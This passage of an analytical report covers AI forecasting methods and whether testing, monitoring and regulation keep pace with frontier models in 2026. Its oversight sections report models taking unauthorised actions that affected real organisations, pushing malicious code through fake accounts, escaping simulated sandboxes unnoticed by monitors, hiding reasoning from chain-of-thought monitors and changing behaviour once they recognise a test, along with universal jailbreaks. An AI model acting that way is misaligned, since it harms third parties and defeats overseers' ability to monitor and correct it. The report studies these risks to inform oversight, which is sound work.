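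| 2027 | 20% | 2% | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| 2028 | 50% | 8% | 19% | 36% | 13% |
| 2029 | 70% | 18% | 31% | 53% | 25% |
| 2030 | 80% | 30% | 43% | 63% | 36% |
| 2031 | 86% | 40% | 52% | 71% | 46% |
| 2032 | 90% | 50% | 60% | 77% | 55% |

Her median was late 2031. The exceptional result moves it two years earlier, to late 2029, while an ordinary one would have moved it only about seven months later, to mid-2032. She has changed her mind only about which trend is right, and her forecast under each trend is the same as before.

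A surprising result can be weak evidence about which explanation is right. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, the previous record was about 5 hours, from a model released two and a half months earlier. Doubling every seven months would have raised the record to about 6.4 hours by then, and doubling every four months to about 7.7. The estimate was well above both, but so imprecise that, by a rough calculation, a result of 12 hours was only 1.3 to 1.8 times as likely on the four-month trend as on the seven-month one. A forecaster who had thought the two trends equally likely should then have given the faster one a probability of at most about 64% from that estimate alone. Cotra relied more on which long tasks the model had solved.

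The likelihood ratio also depends on the question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. METR did not study whether an AI that is superhuman at research would quickly match experts in every other field, so the likelihood ratio for that question is 1 and the odds should not change.

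### When to expect an older trend to return

In early 2025 forecasters had to decide whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had only six data points behind its suggestion that the time horizon had begun to double more quickly. A short run of fast growth is often partly luck, especially when people single it out because it is fast, so it made sense to expect some return to the older rate. Todd often put his forecasts about halfway between the older and newer rates. In August 2025 Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days over the next two years, compared with 135 days so far that year and about 210 historically.

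In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts still expected progress to return fully to the old trend. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened, and they forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original estimate for 2019 to early 2025. Doubling every 4.3 months would have given nearly 6 hours. The same experts gave 2030 as their median for an eight-hour horizon, which implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, longer than any in METR's record. Some may have expected shortages of computing power or data, but it is also likely that many never checked what growth rate their answers implied.

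The fast trend had held for almost two years by November 2026. A forecaster who was initially confident of a return to the old rate should have become slightly less confident with each new measurement. An even split between the two rates was a reasonable guess with six data points, but it gets harder to defend as evidence accumulates.

### Shared evidence, several models and conditions

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In the invented example, a second exceptional result with the same ratio would raise the odds from 2:1 to 12:1, or 92%. If the second result only comes from reanalysing the first one's data, the odds should stay near 2:1. Similarly, people who read ten essays about METR's report in November 2026 had evidence from only one report.

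Forecasters can make the same mistake with their own models. In August 2026 Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his date for an Automated Coder because the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and a footnote in the AI Futures Project's update says that existing views may have influenced those choices. The agreement would have been stronger evidence if three people had each set the parameters for one method without knowing the others' dates.

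Combining models, as the AI Futures Project does by weighting the three methods, is still better than choosing one, as long as the forecaster averages probabilities rather than dates. If one method points to about 2028 and another to about 2044, the average date is 2036, which is unlikely under either method. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps weight on dates near both 2028 and 2044.

Averaging models can't correct a mistake they all share, so careful forecasters also widen the range of dates. Lifland's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown faults. He later thought his own date looked better. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the August model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His final forecast had a median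 of January 2029, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by January 2050, according to Lifland and colleagues. The last 10% of the probability in a forecast like this could fall on almost any later date, so a small change in the chance of a long delay can move the average date by years while barely affecting the median.

Small revisions to a forecast may mean very little. A forecaster who compared his dates with those of Kokotajlo and colleagues soon corrected himself and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a forecaster's median can move by months after rethinking the question, a change of that size between two updates doesn't show that the forecaster has learned anything new about AI.

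A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown has to be adjusted for the chance that one happens. If a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the reader's own forecast should be 75% × 60%, or 45%. Such forecasts are also harder to score. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and unless they define "substantial" beforehand, people will be able to dispute whether a missed date counts against them.

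### Whether people ignore slow news

Tadepalli finds people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". He argues that people update quickly when AI seems to be speeding up and slowly when it seems to be slowing down, and mentions that some posted about feeling physically ill after reading the report. Valentine (2025) had made a related complaint in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, predicting that by 2028 people would admit AGI was taking a little longer than they had thought but still insist it was imminent.

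A forecaster can respond strongly to news of fast progress and weakly to news of slow progress without being biased. In the invented example, the exceptional result raises the probability of the fast trend by 42 percentage points, and an ordinary result lowers it by 12. Before seeing the result, the forecaster should give an ordinary one a 77.5% chance, so the two changes balance on average. She would be biased if she skipped the small reductions, and after a few years of ordinary results her dates would be too early.

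Forecasters who publish numbers moved toward later dates in 2025. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while the steepest curve in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of the year. A commenter in a discussion started by tdo immediately made this comparison and doubted that any model would reach four hours in time. The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. In August 2025 Greenblatt cut his chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and a reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model. The Metaculus median date for AGI slipped by three and a half years between February and October 2025, but had returned to its earlier date by December 2026. The later dates in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) are weaker evidence that forecasters respond to slow progress, because they came largely from new assumptions.

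The scores are also evidence against the charge that forecasters routinely ignore news of slow progress. If they did, they should have overestimated the pace of progress, but most groups underestimated it. Greenblatt's response to the slow news of 2025 now looks like a move in the wrong direction, since the horizon has doubled much faster than every 170 days.

Tadepalli may still be right about people who react on social media and never publish a probability, because nobody can check whether they returned to later dates when the news was slow. He may also be right about November 2026, since it is too early to check any of those revisions. Valentine suggested setting a date in advance for reconsidering, and forecasters could also decide in advance what result would make them reconsider. For example, if METR's next assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models only 1.3 times as fast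 as before, anyone who brought their dates forward because the last assessment found a doubling should reverse most of that change.

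## Whether testing, monitoring and rules keep pace

Companies now replace their best models about as fast as outsiders can check them, and the newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. But these models also misbehave less often in tests, and people have so far managed to halt tests and releases that went wrong. Whether capabilities have outrun oversight therefore depends on the sign one looks for:

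| Possible sign that capabilities have outrun oversight | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies have a better model before outsiders finish checking the last one | Present |
| Test results no longer show how a model will behave in real use | Partly present, and probably getting worse |
| Monitors miss serious misconduct | Present in simulations with weak defences, unknown in real use |
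| The most capable models fall outside the law | Present for some duties in California, but probably not in the European Union |
| Nobody can stop or withdraw a model that fails its tests | Absent |

### How long the checks take

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by about 14 points a year. For scale, GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. The next table shows how long some recent checks and laws took, and how much the record would rise in that time at the same rate.

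| Process | Dates | Time | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the UK government's riskiest AI tests safe to resume | August to October 2026 | 2 months | 2 |
| Explaining the incident that had interrupted those tests | August to October 2026 | 2.6 months | 3 |
| Reviewing Anthropic's report on its mid-July models | July to November 2026 | 3.7 months | 4 |
| California's law on frontier AI, from the first bill to a law in force | February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 months | 27 |
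| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 52 months | 61 |

The first two rows concern the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It also tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how the tests were designed, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI and Anthropic published their explanations eleven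 weeks after AISI first reported the incident, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

An investigation that takes a few months is quick, but a leading model stays the best for roughly that long. Delay sometimes helps evaluators, because they learn from what happens in the meantime. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research, it found the evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field since its release. However, Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April. If models improve faster, evaluators will have less time to learn from one before they have to judge the next.

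Laws take much longer. California's governor vetoed the first bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. The European Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. A law that passes slowly can still work if it sets duties that do not depend on the details of current models. A duty to test each model and report serious incidents will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, but a list of dangerous abilities or a fixed threshold of computing power may be out of date by then.

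### Anthropic's risk report and its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds at which the company plans to strengthen its safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. The baseline takes account of the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. The second way also requires that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would likely bring even greater acceleration.

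Within four months, Anthropic went from telling the public that it had not reached a doubling to announcing that it had met the threshold:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that the risk report covers |
| August | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR examines Anthropic's internal data |
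| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and judges that this model has not itself met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

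METR had access to a private version of the August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the same figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

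In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is much smaller than the error in any such measurement. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in October had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the July figure was about as uncertain, there was roughly a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic could truthfully say that its best estimate was below the threshold, but readers needed to know that the true factor was nearly as likely to be above it. A company could avoid this problem by publishing the probability that it has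 crossed a threshold, or by acting once that probability passes, say, 20%.

Measurements of progress also arrive late. Suppose a developer's ECI score has been rising by 7 points a year and the pace doubles. A single model's score is typically uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, and the extra progress takes five months to add up to that much. In those five months, the developer makes as much progress as it used to make in ten. Mowshowitz notes that the published estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 within six weeks, the sort of revision to expect if the data lag behind the research.

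Basing the decision on expected progress, as Anthropic did in November, is a sensible response to this delay, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it removed its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public assessment. Cotra thinks METR's findings about past progress were already enough to meet the threshold, but Anthropic said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

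Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing to investors. A company about to sell shares can face legal penalties for misleading buyers, so securities law may have done more than any AI law to make this information public.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to search those records for dangerous behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry in September to slow model improvement so that safety work could catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he also wants outside evaluators to work inside the leading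 companies, a proposal Sam Altman of OpenAI supports.

Permanent evaluators could shorten the delay, because they would see new data as it arrived. Their usefulness would depend heavily on how much access they get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August report for METR using only the report's internal version. Reviewers with only that access can find weak arguments, but they cannot find data that the report leaves out. The three reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

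### What monitors can still see

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model has to write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks and does not adjust what it writes to suit a reader. AISI has found that both conditions are becoming less true.

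凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's December tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates, but small errors in them would not explain a nearly sevenfold increase. A model that can do this much mathematics without writing anything could presumably also plan other things that a monitor would not see.

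AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the test does not show how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded unnoticed considerably more often than attempts by earlier models. Attempts by a still newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, succeeded unnoticed less often than those by Mythos 5.2 but more often than those by the earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, even though AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched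 off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions. So monitoring still works against difficult escapes, but companies can rely on it less where their other defences are weak.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The institute had expected the problem. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI would erode unless someone intervened. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated, another case in which people who followed AI closely had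 expected slower change.

OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without writing out their steps when pre-training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. These are among the main ways companies improve their models, so the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

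### Tests that models recognise

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists test awareness among the limitations of the company's findings.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 10% of real cases, it will misbehave in about 1.4% of test cases and 9.1% of real ones, nearly seven times as often. Evaluators could check its behaviour in the test cases where it suspected nothing, but 500 tests would contain only 20 such cases and about two instances of misbehaviour, far too few for a reliable estimate.

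The 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, because a model can notice that it is probably in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, as Anthropic trains its models to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own audits. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and an AI judge then decided whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

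People most need to know how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, but according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either. The awareness might make the model more careful, or it might lead the model to take risks because it treats the consequences as unreal. Anthropic could learn more by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the tests, although altering a model's internal state may also change its behaviour in other ways.

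XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested. If evaluators with close access to the models cannot agree on why a model behaved well, nobody should treat its good behaviour in tests as proof of how it will behave elsewhere.

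### Evidence that safeguards are improving

Measured behaviour has improved a lot, though the cause is uncertain. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 went beyond its permitted limits in 3.1% of scenarios in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because Anthropic measured how often the model overstepped without being told to, while AISI measured how well it could do so when told. The model seems to have become better at breaking out but less inclined to do it. That combination is acceptable if the good behaviour is genuine, but dangerous if it appears only in tests.

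Safeguards against misuse have also become stronger. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing a few hours of expert work would deter most casual users but not a well-funded group.

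AI can help with oversight as well as with research. A company could not hire enough people to read everything its models write, but a monitoring model can do so within minutes. Anthropic's August report describes automated monitoring of how its staff use AI and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. In principle, the progress that makes models more capable could also improve their monitors.

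AI may not speed up the design of safety tests as much as it speeds up capability research, because it is hard to check whether a safety test is any good, and the AI-designed evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues examined were not yet useful. In that case, oversight will fall further behind even though it is improving. A monitor from the same developer as the model it watches may also have the same blind spots.

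Companies sometimes act on bad test results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. This is good evidence that tests can stop a release even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But the delay lasted only weeks, and a company that cancels a release can still use the model for its own research. Brinsa points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

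### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under California's law, a developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, and one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

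Algorithmic progress erodes these lines, because developers can build the same capability with less compute each year. The following table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The first two rates are the central estimates from scaling laws and capability scores, and the third is the median rate at which later models have caught up with earlier ones:

| Time from now | Falling 3× a year | Falling 6× a year | Falling 16× a year |
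|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

A model with this capability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately. It would fall below the EU's after 25 months at the lowest rate, 15 months at the middle rate and 10 months at the highest. The catch-up rate matters most for a law meant to cover followers as well as leaders, but it is also the least certain.

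The problem now affects leading developers as well as followers. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so some of the world's most capable models were probably below California's line. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that line, it still has to meet the duties that apply to developers. The duty to publish a report with each release applies only to models above the line, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The Claude models below California's line could all still be above the EU's, which is 10^25 FLOP.

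Supporters of compute thresholds have a good answer to part of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide how dangerous each one is. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so regulators can prepare. The test-awareness findings point to another advantage, because a model that changes its answers when it recognises a test still cannot alter how much compute was used to train it.

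However, a threshold that misses leading models needs to change. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without a new law and designate models below it on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users. California requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, but legislators would have to make any change. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a threshold would have to be divided by nine every two years. It would soon cover many small developers and university groups, most of whose models would be far behind the frontier.

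Legislators could instead use tests of what a model can do. These measure what legislators care about more directly, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make the results unreliable. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest regulating companies rather than models, covering any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. This suits a company that uses most of its compute for experiments, and it would also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases. It would miss a small developer that caught up cheaply, so regulators would still need the power to designate individual models. Combining that power with company-based rules seems more durable than a threshold set at any fixed number of operations.

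### Agreements to limit the frontier

Voluntary agreements can move much faster than laws. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The three months between signing the accord and hiring auditors is about as long as METR's work at Anthropic took, so the timetable can keep up with the models. But the auditors will start work a month before the standards they should check are due, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty.

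OpenAI has proposed going further and limiting how capable models may become. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that leading developers agree not to cross shared capability limits until researchers can better understand and monitor their models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal eight days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

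Pachocki wants to define the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and lower scores are better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives the figures that OpenAI published for its own models. The last column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms and scored each token:

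| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% |

Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable measure of raw capability while benchmarks have gone out of date within months. He says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear once this measure fell below 0.8. The first ChatGPT scored only about 0.2 higher, so a limit based on it would need very precise measurement. Companies would have to agree on a secret test text and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

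Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The Claude Sonnet models that improved with almost no change in prediction error are evidence for his objection. He also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate. A company could presumably make a model worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful.

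Kaplan's third objection is that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The OpenAI study of monitoring makes this objection more important. The best argument for a perplexity limit is probably that it would slow the growth of models' ability to reason without writing. But if companies responded with more reinforcement learning, models might become better at controlling what they write, which would undo some of the benefit to monitoring. An agreement could avoid this by also directly limiting how much a model can do without visible reasoning, which AISI already measures.

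Any such limit would also have to cover models that companies never release, because companies use them for much of the work of building the next ones. Outsiders cannot measure the perplexity of a model they cannot access, so developers would have to trust each other's figures or let auditors check them.
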